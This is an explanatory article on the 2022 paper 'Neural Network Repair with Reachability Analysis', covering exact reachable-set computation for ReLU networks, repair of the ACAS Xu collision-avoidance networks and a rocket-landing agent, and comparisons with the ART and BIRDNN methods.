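# Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis (Yang, Johnson and coauthors, FORMATS 2022)

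## The repair problem and how success is defined

Neural network repair means changing a trained network's parameters so that it obeys safety rules it used to break. It complements formal verification, which proves statements about everything a system can do instead of sampling some of its behaviour. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) describes a repair method for one common family of networks. The method computes every input on which a network breaks a rule, retrains the network to remove those violations, and repeats until a verifier finds none left or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

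Xiaodong Yang and Taylor T. Johnson of Vanderbilt University wrote the paper with Tom Yamaguchi, Bardh Hoxha and Danil Prokhorov of Toyota's North American research and development arm, and Hoang-Dung Tran of the University of Nebraska, Lincoln. Johnson directs a Vanderbilt laboratory that builds verification tools for autonomous systems. A preprint with the same title, *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021), came out in August 2021. It states the problem differently and uses a different set of aircraft networks, so its numbers do not apply to the conference paper, which appeared at FORMATS 2022, a conference on the formal modelling of timed systems. Yang's doctoral dissertation, *Reachability Analysis and Repair of Deep Neural Networks in Autonomous Systems* (2022), presents the method together with the geometric analysis it depends on. Johnson chaired the dissertation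 committee. The code is part of *Veritex*, a Python tool that takes in a network and a list of safety properties, computes where the network violates them, and can output a repaired network. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues introduced the tool in *Safety Verification and Repair of Deep Neural Networks* at a machine-learning workshop in 2022.

### What testing misses

A neural network controller is a function. Sensor measurements go in, numbers come out, and a vehicle acts on those numbers. Between input and output lie hidden layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it and adds a constant. In a ReLU network (the letters stand for "rectified linear unit") the unit then passes the result on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. For a whole hidden layer $i$ with values $V_i$, weights $W_i$ and constants $B_i$,

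$$V_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i V_{i-1} + B_i), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

Training sets the weights and constants, which together are the network's parameters, $\theta$. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network is linear. The graph of a ReLU network therefore consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, and some pieces can be very small.

Small pieces are what defeats testing. Take a network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and three hidden units, whose output is

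$$f(x) = 1000\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.500) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.501) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.502)\big].$$

The output is 0 everywhere except between 0.500 and 0.502, where it climbs to 1 and falls back. Suppose any output of 0.5 or more would cause a crash. An engineer who tries $x = 0, 0.01, 0.02, \ldots, 1$ gets 0 all 101 times and wrongly concludes that the network is safe. A finer grid would catch this spike but miss a narrower one. With five inputs, a grid with 100 values per input has ten billion points and still leaves gaps.

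In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) made the same objection to the testing of aircraft collision-avoidance software. Earlier certification work had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can prove that a continuous function has no faults between the points tested. A low error rate on a random sample does bound the likely error rate on further inputs from the same source, but Cohen and Stricman (2022) point out in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* that this kind of guarantee is not enough when an application needs a specific property to hold.

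### Safety properties, reachable sets and verification

Yang and colleagues define a safety property $P$ as a box of inputs $I$, given by a lower and an upper bound on each input, and a set of forbidden outputs $U$, which the network must never produce for any input in the box. $U$ is either a convex set described by linear inequalities, $Ay + b \le 0$, or a union of several such sets. In the spike example, the box is the interval from 0 to 1 and the forbidden set is $y \ge 0.5$.

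The reachable set $O = N(I)$ contains every output that the network can produce from the box. The network is safe on $P$ if the reachable set and the forbidden set have no point in common,

$$O \cap U = \emptyset,$$

and verification is the work of proving that this holds or showing that it does not. The spike network has the reachable set $[0, 1]$, which overlaps the forbidden set, so it is unsafe. The inputs responsible are those from 0.5005 to 0.5015, a thousandth of the box.

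An exact analysis computes $O$. An over-approximation computes a simpler set that is certain to contain $O$ but can be much larger. The crudest method bounds each hidden unit separately and adds up the bounds as if the units varied independently. For the spike network, this gives outputs anywhere from −998 to 998. If the larger set contains no forbidden outputs, the network is safe, but if it contains some, the network may or may not be safe. Exact analysis always gives an answer but takes more computing time. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Trying each unit as on or off would mean up to $2^{300}$ cases for a network with 300 hidden units.

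### ACAS Xu and its Property 2

The paper's main test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose networks each have 300 hidden units. The system tracks an intruding aircraft and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Its designers worked out the decision rule by dynamic programming, which scores each advisory in each of a vast number of situations. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the resulting table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Reduced to 120 million situations, it still took over 2 gigabytes, while older certified avionics would need it to be below about 120 megabytes. A neural network trained to reproduce the scores took roughly a thousandth of the reduced table's space.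 In simulation, it did better than the table on most measures because it smooths over the jumps between grid points.

The networks that researchers verify and repair are an early prototype of this idea. According to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), the decision logic still runs on lookup tables, which take up several gigabytes for the horizontal manoeuvres alone, and networks are one of the compressed forms that researchers have explored.

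Seven quantities describe an encounter. The developers of the prototype used nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and five for the previous advisory, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and five outputs, one score per advisory. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score. The table of Julian and colleagues and the networks in the 2021 preprint follow the opposite convention, in which the highest score determines the advisory.

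Katz and colleagues wrote ten safety properties for the 45 networks, and Yang and colleagues took them over. Property 2 covers encounters in which the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away (about 17 kilometres) and flies at 60 feet per second or less, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 or more. Under those conditions "clear of conflict" must not get the highest score. In other words, it must not rank as the worst thing to do. If $y_1$ is the score for clear of conflict, the forbidden set consists of all outputs with

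$$y_1 \ge y_2, \quad y_1 \ge y_3, \quad y_1 \ge y_4, \quad y_1 \ge y_5,$$

which is a convex set of the required form.

Property 2 is a weak requirement. A network that ranks "clear of conflict" fourth out of five advisories satisfies it, even though the network advises a turn to avoid a slow aircraft 17 kilometres away. Violating the property may also be harmless. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of the 36 networks to which it applies, but report that the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may get another turning advisory even when the intruder is far away. In this literature, "unsafe" means that a network violates a written property. Aviation engineers have to judge whether that property describes a real danger, because neither verification nor repair can show this.

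### Three repair problems

When a verifier finds a violation, it typically returns a counterexample, an input on which the network goes wrong, but this doesn't show which parameters to change. Cohen and Stricman show how much harder repair is than verification. Verification means checking whether the rule holds for all inputs $x$ with the parameters fixed, while repair means determining whether there are new parameters $\hat{w}$ for which the rule holds for all $x$. The search for parameters therefore contains a complete verification problem. They place repair one level above NP in the standard ranking of computational difficulty. Their own method uses a logic solver for the whole problem and handles networks with up to a few hundred parameters, whereas a single ACAS Xu network has about 13,000.

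Yang and colleagues repair a network by retraining it, and they define three versions of the task. The first, plain repair, starts with a network $f_\theta$ that violates at least one of a set of safety properties. The task is to train new parameters $\theta'$, starting from $\theta$, so that $f_{\theta'}$ satisfies all of the properties.

Read literally, this definition of success permits absurd solutions. For example, a network could ignore its inputs and always output 0 for clear of conflict, −1 for strong left and 1 for everything else. It would satisfy the first four ACAS Xu properties because clear of conflict never has the highest or lowest score. No other properties apply to 40 of the 45 networks, so a verifier would accept this network in place of any of those 40, even though an aircraft using it would turn hard left forever.

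Minimal repair, the second problem, is meant to rule such things out by also requiring the new parameters to stay as close as possible to the old ones, minimising the distance $\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert$. The motive is sound, but distance between parameters is an imperfect measure of difference in behaviour. Yang, Johnson and coauthors warn that a subtle change in parameters can have a large effect on what a network does. A large change can also have no effect. For example, doubling all the weights into a ReLU unit, along with its bias, and halving the weights out of it leaves every output the same.

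So "Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis" also measures performance directly. For a classifier, it counts how often the repaired network agrees with the original on a finite set of test inputs, and for a network that predicts quantities, it uses the prediction error. It also examines how far the reachable set has moved. The 2021 preprint included performance in the problem statement, as a threshold the repaired network must meet. The 2022 version requires only safety and reports performance afterwards. A successful repair therefore comes with a proof of safety for the infinitely many inputs in the box, but only an estimate of accuracy from a sample.

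The third problem concerns reinforcement learning, in which a network, called an agent, learns by trial and error from rewards instead of from a fixed set of correct answers. Its inputs are states of the environment and its outputs are actions, so a safety property pairs a box of states with a set of forbidden actions. The task is to use further interaction with the environment to produce an agent that satisfies every property while earning as much reward as possible. Average reward over trial runs replaces accuracy as the measure of performance. The paper's example is a controller that lands a simulated rocket on a barge.

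### The remedies that came before

Yang and colleagues sort earlier methods of repairing networks into two groups and criticise both. One group starts from individual bad inputs and adjusts the weights that seem responsible. Arachne, by Sohn, Kang and Yoo, uses a fitness score to search for such weights. Other methods locate a faulty parameter and correct it by constraint solving, or treat the repair of a single layer as an optimisation problem. Yang and colleagues object that these methods fix the inputs they are given but cannot produce a provably safe network, and that a change made to fix a few points may disrupt the network's behaviour on other inputs. In the spike example, correcting the output at $x = 0.501$ does not guarantee a correct output at $x = 0.5008$.

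This complaint is too broad to apply to the whole group. The paper's survey includes a method by Goldberger, Katz and colleagues that modifies the output layer and then uses a verifier to prove the result correct. The second half, about side effects, is more justified.

The other group works during training. Ordinary adversarial training feeds a network deliberately difficult inputs and offers no guarantee of safety. Some later methods do offer one by over-approximating the reachable set at each step and training the network until even the worst point of the enlarged set is acceptable. Yang, Johnson and coauthors do not dispute that the network is safe if these methods succeed, but they object to the loss of accuracy. The approximation error builds up from layer to layer, and for a large input box or a complicated network, training ends up correcting for outputs that the network could never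 produce.

In the spike example, reducing the factor of 1000 to 400 makes the true outputs run from 0 to 0.4, so the network is safe and needs no further change. But the unit-by-unit bound still runs from −399.2 to 399.2, and a training procedure that relied on it would keep changing a network that was already correct. Practical methods, including ART, which Yang and colleagues compared with their own method, use tighter bounds but can cause unnecessary changes in the same way. Yang and colleagues instead compute the unsafe outputs exactly, which requires solving an NP-complete problem in every round of retraining.

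## Finding the unsafe regions and retraining the network

In each round of repair, a geometric computation first finds every input in a property's box that leads to a forbidden output. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, then moves those outputs towards safe values by making many small parameter changes that each lower an error score.

### Cutting up the input box

The algorithm passes the whole input box through the network one layer at a time. Each layer's weights and biases stretch, rotate or shift the set, which stays convex and flat-sided. The algorithm then applies the ReLUs one unit at a time. Let $z$ be the unit's value before the ReLU. If $z$ is positive throughout the set, the set stays the same. If $z$ is negative throughout, the ReLU flattens the set onto $z = 0$. If $z$ changes sign within the set, the algorithm cuts the set along $z = 0$, leaves the positive part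 unchanged, flattens the negative part, and continues with both.

After the last layer, the algorithm has convex sets $S_1, \ldots, S_m$ whose union is exactly the reachable set. It intersects each $S_k$ with the forbidden outputs and traces any overlap back to the inputs that produce it. Those inputs form a convex piece of a single linear region.

The spike network from the previous section has three units, which cut the interval from 0 to 1 at 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. Only the two inner pieces produce forbidden outputs. On the first, the network computes $y = 1000(x - 0.5)$, so inputs between 0.5005 and 0.501 are unsafe. On the second, it computes $y = 1000(0.502 - x)$, so inputs between 0.501 and 0.5015 are unsafe.

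Three units produced four pieces here because each cut fell inside only one existing piece. If every unit had cut every piece, there would be eight, and the 2021 preprint gives the worst case as $2^n$ sets for $n$ units. This bound on the algorithm is loose when a network has few inputs. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) give the number of linear regions as at most of order $n^{hd}$ for $h$ hidden layers of $n$ units and $d$ inputs. For an ACAS Xu network, that is about $10^{51}$, while $2^{300}$ is about $10^{90}$. Typical networks seem to have far fewer regions. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) argue that each unit adds only a few cuts along any line through the input space, provided its value doesn't change too steeply. The number of regions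 then grows like the total number of units raised to the number of inputs, which is in the trillions for ACAS Xu. A property's box often covers only a small part of the input space. The documentation for *Veritex* allows about two minutes for verifying all the instances in its benchmark.

Froese and colleagues showed that listing the regions is essentially the best possible approach if the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, an assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted that hypothesis, so the Froese result no longer rules out a faster algorithm. Verification is still NP-complete regardless of the hypothesis, and the refutation doesn't in itself supply a better verifier.

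### Corners and facets

A single analysis may handle a great many sets, so each step has to be fast, and its speed depends on how the computer stores a set. Yang and colleagues store the set's corners (vertices) and a table, called the facet-vertex incidence matrix, that records which corners lie on which flat sides (facets). Since $z$ is linear across the set, its largest and smallest values occur at corners, so the algorithm gets exact bounds by evaluating $z$ once per corner. If each set were stored as a list of inequalities, the computer would have to solve optimisation problems called linear programs, for every unit and every set, to find out whether $z$ changes sign.

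For a square with sides of length 1, the matrix is:

| Facet | A (0, 0) | B (1, 0) | C (1, 1) | D (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Top | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the next unit computes $z = x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$. At the four corners $z$ equals −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5, so it changes sign and the square must be cut. New corners appear where the cut crosses an edge, and the matrix shows which corners share an edge. In two dimensions, these are the pairs with a facet in common. (In $d$ dimensions they need $d-1$ facets in common, as long as exactly $d$ facets meet at every corner, as in a box.) Only corner A is on the negative side. It shares the bottom facet with B and the left facet with D, but none with C, so the new corners are on edges AB and AD, at (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). The cut divides the square into a triangle and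 a pentagon.

Applying a layer's weights moves the corners but doesn't change the matrix. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, had already used this property with a fuller record, the face lattice, which lists the faces of every dimension. For a five-dimensional input box, the lattice lists 243 faces, including the box itself, while the matrix records only the 10 facets and 32 corners.

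The algorithm can trace an overlap back to its inputs without running the network backwards, because the face-lattice method stores each output set with the part of the input box it came from and the linear map that connects the two. The output alone would not be enough, because flattening destroys information. In the spike network, for example, every input from 0 to 0.5 gives the same output. If a cut creates a new output corner 30% of the way along an edge, the matching input corner lies 30% of the way along the matching input edge. To intersect a set with the forbidden outputs, the algorithm cuts it once for each inequality. This yields pairs of corners, each an unsafe input with its unsafe output, which become the training examples for the second half of the round.

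Storing corners scales poorly because their number doubles with every input. The rocket lander's nine inputs give 512 corners, which is manageable, but a box around a small image of 784 pixels would have $2^{784}$.

### Discarding safe sets early

The algorithm does much of its cutting on sets that turn out to be harmless. The preprint therefore adds a filter based on an over-approximation called V-zono. V-zono is related to the zonotope, a shape made by adding line segments together. Zonotope methods avoid cutting by enclosing both cases of an undecided unit in a single band. For instance, if $z$ runs from −1 to 3, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ always lies between $0.75z$ and $0.75z + 0.75$. The resulting output set is larger than the true one, but the algorithm computes it quickly.

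Before cutting a set further, the algorithm uses this estimate to bound the set's possible outputs after the remaining layers. If the enlarged output set contains nothing forbidden, the algorithm drops the set without cutting it further. Otherwise it makes the exact cuts for one more layer and tests each piece. It works depth-first, finishing one piece before starting the next, so only a few pieces occupy memory at once. Because the filter removes only sets that are certain to be safe, the unsafe regions the algorithm finds are still exact. The algorithm no longer computes the full reachable set, which repair doesn't need.

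On average, the combined method ran 4.7 times faster than exact analysis alone on the rocket-lander networks and used 64.5% less memory. It showed no clear gain on HorizontalCAS, the preprint's aircraft benchmark. Testing each set takes time, so the filter helps only where it prevents a lot of later cutting.

The conference paper describes the exact computation without this filter. The computation can require a lot of memory. *Veritex* specifies at least 32 GB to reproduce 33 of the 35 ACAS Xu repairs, and a 384 GB machine to reproduce all 35.

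### Measuring the distance to safety

Retraining needs a loss, a number that falls as the network improves. For an unsafe output $y$, Yang and colleagues find the shortest step $\Delta y$ to the boundary of the forbidden set and aim slightly past it:

$$\hat{y} = y + (1 + \delta)\,\Delta y,$$

where $\delta$ is a very small positive number. Under Property 2, for example, the shortest step lowers the score for "clear of conflict" and raises the runner-up's by the same amount until the two are level. The repair loss adds up the distances from all the corners to their targets,

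$$L_u(\theta) = \sum_{k} \sum_{j} \big\lVert y_j(x_j, \theta) - \hat{y}_j \big\rVert,$$

where $k$ runs over the unsafe pieces, $j$ runs over the corners of each piece, and the experiments use ordinary Euclidean distance. With several properties, the losses for each are added together.

Earlier methods that combined training with reachability analysis used only the worst point, the unsafe output furthest from safety. Yang and colleagues use every corner of the unsafe region, partly because they object to over-approximation. Another reason is that the unsafe set may not be convex, which makes its worst point hard to find by linear programming. They also say that skipping the search for the worst corner saves a lot of time, and that corners spread over the whole region describe it better than one extreme point does.

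The point about time is weak because the sum requires the distance for every corner, and finding the largest of those distances takes almost no extra time. The point about coverage is better, although the sum weights each part of the unsafe region by its number of corners rather than its volume. In the spike example, the input 0.501 is a corner of both unsafe pieces, so it counts twice. A part of the unsafe region that the network cuts into many slivers will dominate the loss.

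Yang and colleagues also mistakenly state that the worst output is always one of the corners. This is true if a single inequality defines the forbidden set, but it can fail when there are several. Suppose a network computes $y = 3x$ for inputs from 0 to 1, and outputs from 1 to 2 are forbidden. The unsafe outputs have two corners, 1 and 2, and both are at distance zero from safety. The worst output is 1.5, in the middle. The published formula gives a loss of zero, so retraining has nothing to correct, even though a third of the inputs are unsafe. The exact check would still report the violation, so this kind of flaw can make a repair fail but cannot produce a false proof of safety.

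Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, compared repair using the worst counterexample with repair using the first one the verifier found. Using the worst one often took fewer rounds, but finding it took longer, and on ACAS Xu networks the first-found version was consistently faster overall. They did not test training on all corners at once, but their result suggests that Yang and colleagues lose little by not singling out the worst point. The preprint had still written its loss as a maximum over the unsafe inputs.

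### Holding on to the old behaviour

Plain repair uses $L_u$ and nothing else, so it needs no training data. Since only the unsafe behaviour then guides the retraining, Yang and colleagues keep the learning rate (the size of each parameter change) at 0.001 to avoid disturbing the rest. Minimal repair adds a second term, the error on a set of data points $(x_i, t_i)$:

$$L_c(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert y_i(x_i, \theta) - t_i \rVert, \qquad \text{minimise } \alpha L_u(\theta) + \beta L_c(\theta), \quad \alpha + \beta = 1.$$

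The original ACAS Xu training data is not public, so Yang and coauthors drew 10,000 random inputs from the networks' input space and used the original network's outputs as the targets. They tried three pairs of weights $(\alpha, \beta)$, (0.2, 0.8), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2), each at two learning rates, and kept the best of the six results for each network. The weights are hard to interpret on their own because both loss terms are written as sums, so the balance between them also depends on the number of data points and the number of corners, which changes from round to round.

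After computing the unsafe regions, the program trains the network for 200 epochs (passes through the examples) and then analyses it again. It stops once the network satisfies every property, or after 100 rounds. The printed pseudocode passes the original network to the analysis each time, but the accompanying text makes clear that the current one is meant. A later book chapter, *Metacognition with Neural Network Verification and Repair Using Veritex* (2025), describes the same loop of retraining until the specifications hold. The published argument does not show that the loop must succeed within 100 rounds. The rocket lander repair also uses the unsafe regions, but its retraining is based on rewards.

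Calling this repair "minimal" overstates what the procedure achieves. Its loss does not include the parameter distance that defines minimal repair. Yang and colleagues present $L_c$ as a measure of parameter change, but it measures output error on data. Boetius and colleagues list training loss and parameter distance as separate ways to judge how well a repair preserves a network, and the two can disagree, as the earlier example of rescaled weights shows. Output error is arguably the better choice, but there is no proof that the method minimises either quantity. Gradient descent on a weighted sum finds some compromise, and the loop stops at the first safe network it reaches. According to the *Veritex* documentation, repeated runs may produce different networks.

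Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, use a verifier to search for a change to the weights of the output layer. If their procedure converges, the change it returns is provably the smallest. This is a narrower problem than the one addressed by Yang and colleagues, who retrain the whole network.

### A repair worked by hand

The following network is an illustration and does not come from the paper. It has one input, two hidden units and one adjustable weight:

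$$y = w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad w = 2, \quad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

Outputs of 1.5 or more are forbidden. Both units switch at $x = 0$, so the box splits into two pieces. The output is $y = -x$ on the left piece, where it never exceeds 1, and $y = 2x$ on the right piece, where it reaches 2. The forbidden outputs the network can produce therefore run from 1.5 to 2, and they come from the inputs $[0.75, 1]$. The training examples are the two corners of this unsafe region: $x = 0.75$ with output 1.5, and $x = 1$ with output 2.

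Let the overshoot $\delta$ be 1%. The output 2 has to fall by 0.5 to reach the boundary, so its target is $2 - 1.01 \times 0.5 = 1.495$. The output 1.5 is already on the boundary. Its shortest step is zero, 1% of zero is still zero, and its target stays at 1.5, which is itself forbidden. With the targets held fixed during retraining, the loss is

$$L_u(w) = |0.75w - 1.5| + |w - 1.495|.$$

The first term penalizes any change to $w$, while the second falls as $w$ decreases from 2 to 1.495. The second has the steeper slope over that range, 1 against 0.75, so the minimum is at $w = 1.495$. The largest output is now 1.495, and the network is safe after one round. With squared error, a common alternative in training, the minimum would have been at about $w = 1.68$, and the network would have remained unsafe.

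The repair also changes outputs that were already safe. At $x = 0.5$, the output falls from 1 to 0.7475. The output falls by about a quarter for every positive input, because the same weight controls both the safe and unsafe outputs. A network with 13,000 parameters can more easily change one region without affecting another, but neighbouring inputs still share weights.

To protect the old behaviour, we can add the data point $(0.5, 1)$, which contributes the error $|0.5w - 1|$. With a weight of 0.8 on repair and 0.2 on data, the total loss between 1.495 and 2 has a slope of $0.8 \times 0.25 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, which is positive, so $w$ still drops to 1.495. The network is safe, but the output at 0.5 is again 0.7475, so the data point has made no difference. With equal weights, the slope is $0.5 \times 0.25 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = -0.125$, so lowering $w$ increases the total loss. The minimum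 stays at $w = 2$, and the network remains unsafe however many rounds of retraining follow. In this example, repair works only if the repair weight is above two thirds. Of the three pairs of weights that Yang and colleagues tried, only (0.8, 0.2) meets that condition.

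## Results on aircraft collision avoidance and rocket landing

Of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 35 violate at least one safety property that applies to them, and *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* reports attempts to repair all 35. Katz and colleagues had counted 36 unsafe networks, and Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to numerical rounding. Because computers store numbers to limited precision, rounding can reverse the order of two nearly tied scores, and a verifier may then report a violation that the network doesn't have.

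The team tested each network's repairs on 5,000 points drawn uniformly from the input space and labelled with the original network's outputs. Minimal repair trains on 10,000 points drawn and labelled the same way. The rival method, ART, also trains on those 10,000 points and ran with its default settings.

### How ART works

*ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) trains a network and proves it safe in the same loop. It over-approximates the set of outputs the network might produce and measures how far the worst point in that over-approximation lies from the safe region. It then adds this distance to the ordinary training error and reduces the sum by gradient descent. Once the distance reaches zero, the network is guaranteed to be safe.

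A loose enclosure can make a network look much worse than it is. ART therefore has an optional refinement step that cuts pieces of the input box in half, because smaller pieces have tighter enclosures. Each round of refinement cuts the pieces with the largest distances, up to 200 at a time.

Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that decides whether a car should report or ignore an object ahead. Over the whole input box, the crudest bounds allow the score for "ignore" to exceed the score for "report" by as much as 11.875. After one cut along each of the two inputs, the largest bound for any quarter of the box is 9.125. The true gap therefore can't exceed 9.125, so part of the first figure came from the looseness of the bounds. ART needed 11 rounds of training and 76 pieces to produce a provably safe network.

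### Repairs and accuracy

| Method | Networks repaired | Lowest accuracy | Mean accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 33 of 35 | 88.74% | 94.87% | 99.92% |
| ART with refinement | 35 of 35 | 90.38% | 96.23% | 99.92% |
| Plain repair | 35 of 35 | 98.66% | 99.74% | 100% |
| Minimal repair | 35 of 35 | 99.38% | 99.83% | 100% |

A network repaired by ART with refinement differs from the original on an average of about 189 of 5,000 test points. The figure is 13 after plain repair and 8 or 9 after minimal repair.

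The small gap between plain and minimal repair is weak evidence that the extra data term helps. The figures for minimal repair are the best of six settings for each network, while plain repair had only one setting. Yang and colleagues themselves call the difference trivial and note that the two aims of minimal repair can conflict.

The gap between either method and ART is much larger. Lin and colleagues had obtained almost the same figures with ART, their own tool, so the gap doesn't come from running it badly. With refinement, their mean accuracy was 96.10% and ART repaired all 36 networks they counted as unsafe; without it, the mean was 94.45% and ART repaired 34.

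Yang and colleagues suspect that over-approximation causes ART's loss of accuracy. In a second experiment that fits this explanation, Lin and colleagues ran ART on the nine networks that were already safe, and mean accuracy was still only 96.25%. Those networks needed no repair, so the loss must come from the way ART trains. The repair loop of Yang and colleagues would have found no violation in these networks and returned them unchanged.

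Over-approximation may be only part of the explanation. To preserve accuracy, ART uses cross-entropy, a training error that rewards the network for choosing the same advisory as before but doesn't hold the five scores at their old values, whereas minimal repair penalises any change in the scores. The experiment compares two complete training procedures and doesn't test ART's with exact unsafe regions in place of its enclosures, so it doesn't isolate the effect of over-approximation.

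The two methods also differ in how accuracy changes during repair. Under ART with refinement, accuracy drops sharply in the first rounds, in some cases below 20%, and then rises again. Yang and colleagues speculate that ART first makes the network safe by changing it drastically, and that the network then relearns its old behaviour from the training points. Under plain repair, the plotted accuracy stays between 98.5% and 100%.

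Lin and colleagues had earlier tried training eight of the networks on individual points, either 5,000 samples from the properties' input boxes or counterexamples from a separate verifier. Both versions failed to make most of the networks safe, which Lin and colleagues took as a sign of how hard it is to repair a network from counterexamples. Plain repair also trains on individual bad inputs, but it succeeded all 35 times, probably because it uses the corners of the entire unsafe region and recomputes them in each round, after retraining has moved the region.

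### What the accuracy figure measures

Accuracy in these tests means agreement with the original, faulty network. If the repair corrects the advice at a test point inside the unsafe region, the correction counts as an error. Lin and colleagues therefore call test sets drawn from unsafe networks "unauthentic", so they added the nine safe networks.

Property 2 makes high agreement easier to achieve. A repair can satisfy it by moving "clear of conflict" from last place to fourth, which changes no advisory and so gives the network 100% agreement. Since Katz and colleagues found violations of Property 2 in nearly every network it applies to, many of the 35 repairs may not have needed to change any advisories.

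The figures also do not measure collisions. The test points are spread evenly over the input space, while real encounters are not, and a disagreement between a weak and a strong left turn counts the same as one between turning left and turning right. Finding out whether the repaired networks keep aircraft further apart would require testing them in simulated encounters, as Julian and colleagues did with their compressed networks, but Yang and colleagues did not do this.

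### The outputs of network N21

Yang and colleagues computed the reachable sets of one network, N21, before and after repair to see how much a repair changes a network beyond its choice of advisory. Properties 1 to 4 apply to N21, which violates only Property 2. Its reachable sets have five dimensions, one per score, so the published plots show two scores at a time.

In the plots for Properties 1 and 2, both methods remove the unsafe part of the set. Plain repair leaves the rest almost where it was, while ART moves and reshapes it. Plain repair's small change is easiest to see in $y_5$, the score for a strong right turn. In most of the violations, $y_5$ was second to "clear of conflict", and the repair loss pushes those two scores towards each other and doesn't act on the other three.

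The plots for Properties 3 and 4 are more informative because N21 already satisfied both. Plain repair hardly changes the reachable set for these properties, but ART changes all of it. Yang and colleagues conclude that over-approximation made ART repair the network needlessly. Cross-entropy could have had a similar effect, since it allows the scores to change as long as the ranking at the top stays the same.

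These plots cover only one of the 35 networks. A reachable set also shows which outputs occur, but not which inputs produce them. For example, $y = x$ and $y = 1 - x$ have the same reachable set on the interval from 0 to 1, but they disagree everywhere except at the midpoint. An unchanged set is therefore limited evidence that a repair preserved a network's behaviour, and judging this for N21 also requires the accuracy figures.

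### The price of exactness

For 33 of the 35 networks, repair with exact analysis took 65.5 seconds on average, compared with 71.4 for ART and 89.2 for ART with refinement. Its running times varied much more, from 7.4 to 230.1 seconds, while ART never took longer than 100.3.

The other two networks, N19 and N29, have to satisfy Properties 7 and 8, whose input boxes are large. Repairing N19 took 7,173 seconds, about two hours, and repairing N29 took 3,635, while ART took 66 and 72 seconds. The N19 and N29 repairs account for more than 80% of the total time for all 35 networks. Including them raises the average to about 370 seconds per network, roughly five times ART's.

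The reproduction package in *Veritex* shows the same split, allowing about 40 minutes for plain repair of the 33 easier networks and 280 minutes for all 35. A full run, with minimal repair, ART and the figures, takes almost 13 hours. The developers tested the package on a rented cloud machine with 384 GB of memory, although the paper reports using a desktop computer with 128 GB. Repeating the experiment should give the same number of successes, but the repaired networks may differ.

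In *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023) showed how much time a repair can save by giving up exactness. Their tool, BIRDNN, samples inputs from the region where a network misbehaves and sorts them into good and bad. For each bad input, it averages the good outputs closest to the bad one and uses the result as the new target. If the average is itself forbidden, it uses the single closest good output instead. It then retrains the network on these targets.

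BIRDNN repaired N29 in 87 seconds, while *Veritex* took 2,167 seconds on the same machine. BIRDNN repaired N19 in 175 seconds, but *Veritex* reached the three-hour limit, so Liang and colleagues used a published *Veritex* time of 11,251 seconds, measured on different hardware, for comparison. On N33, an easier network, BIRDNN took 1.3 seconds and *Veritex* took 5. After repair with either tool, all three networks scored 100% on 5,000 test points.

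But the only evidence that BIRDNN's networks are safe comes from those test points. Liang and colleagues describe their guarantee as probabilistic. It estimates how likely a network is to obey the rule on a sampled input, so it would miss a small region between the samples where the network breaks the rule. BIRDNN saves most of its time by skipping the computation that Yang and colleagues use to prove their networks safe. An exact check of the finished networks would have shown whether BIRDNN's repairs had removed every violation.

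### Repairing an agent that lands a rocket

The second case study, which has no table of correct answers, simulates the first stage of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket landing on a moving barge. The agent sets the main engine's power and angle $\varphi$, and the thrust $F_S$ of two small thrusters near the top. The sign of $F_S$ determines which thruster fires. The agent's nine inputs are the rocket's position relative to the barge (two numbers), its velocity (two numbers), its tilt $\theta$, the rate $\omega$ at which the tilt is changing, and the previous value of each of the agent's three controls.

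Two safety properties are meant to stop the rocket from tipping over:

| | Property 1 | Property 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt | −20° to −6° | 6° to 20° |
| Rate of tilt | $\omega < 0$ | $\omega \ge 0$ |
| Previous engine angle and side thrust | both zero or negative | both zero or positive |
| Required action | $\varphi < 0$ or $F_S < 0$ | $\varphi > 0$ or $F_S > 0$ |

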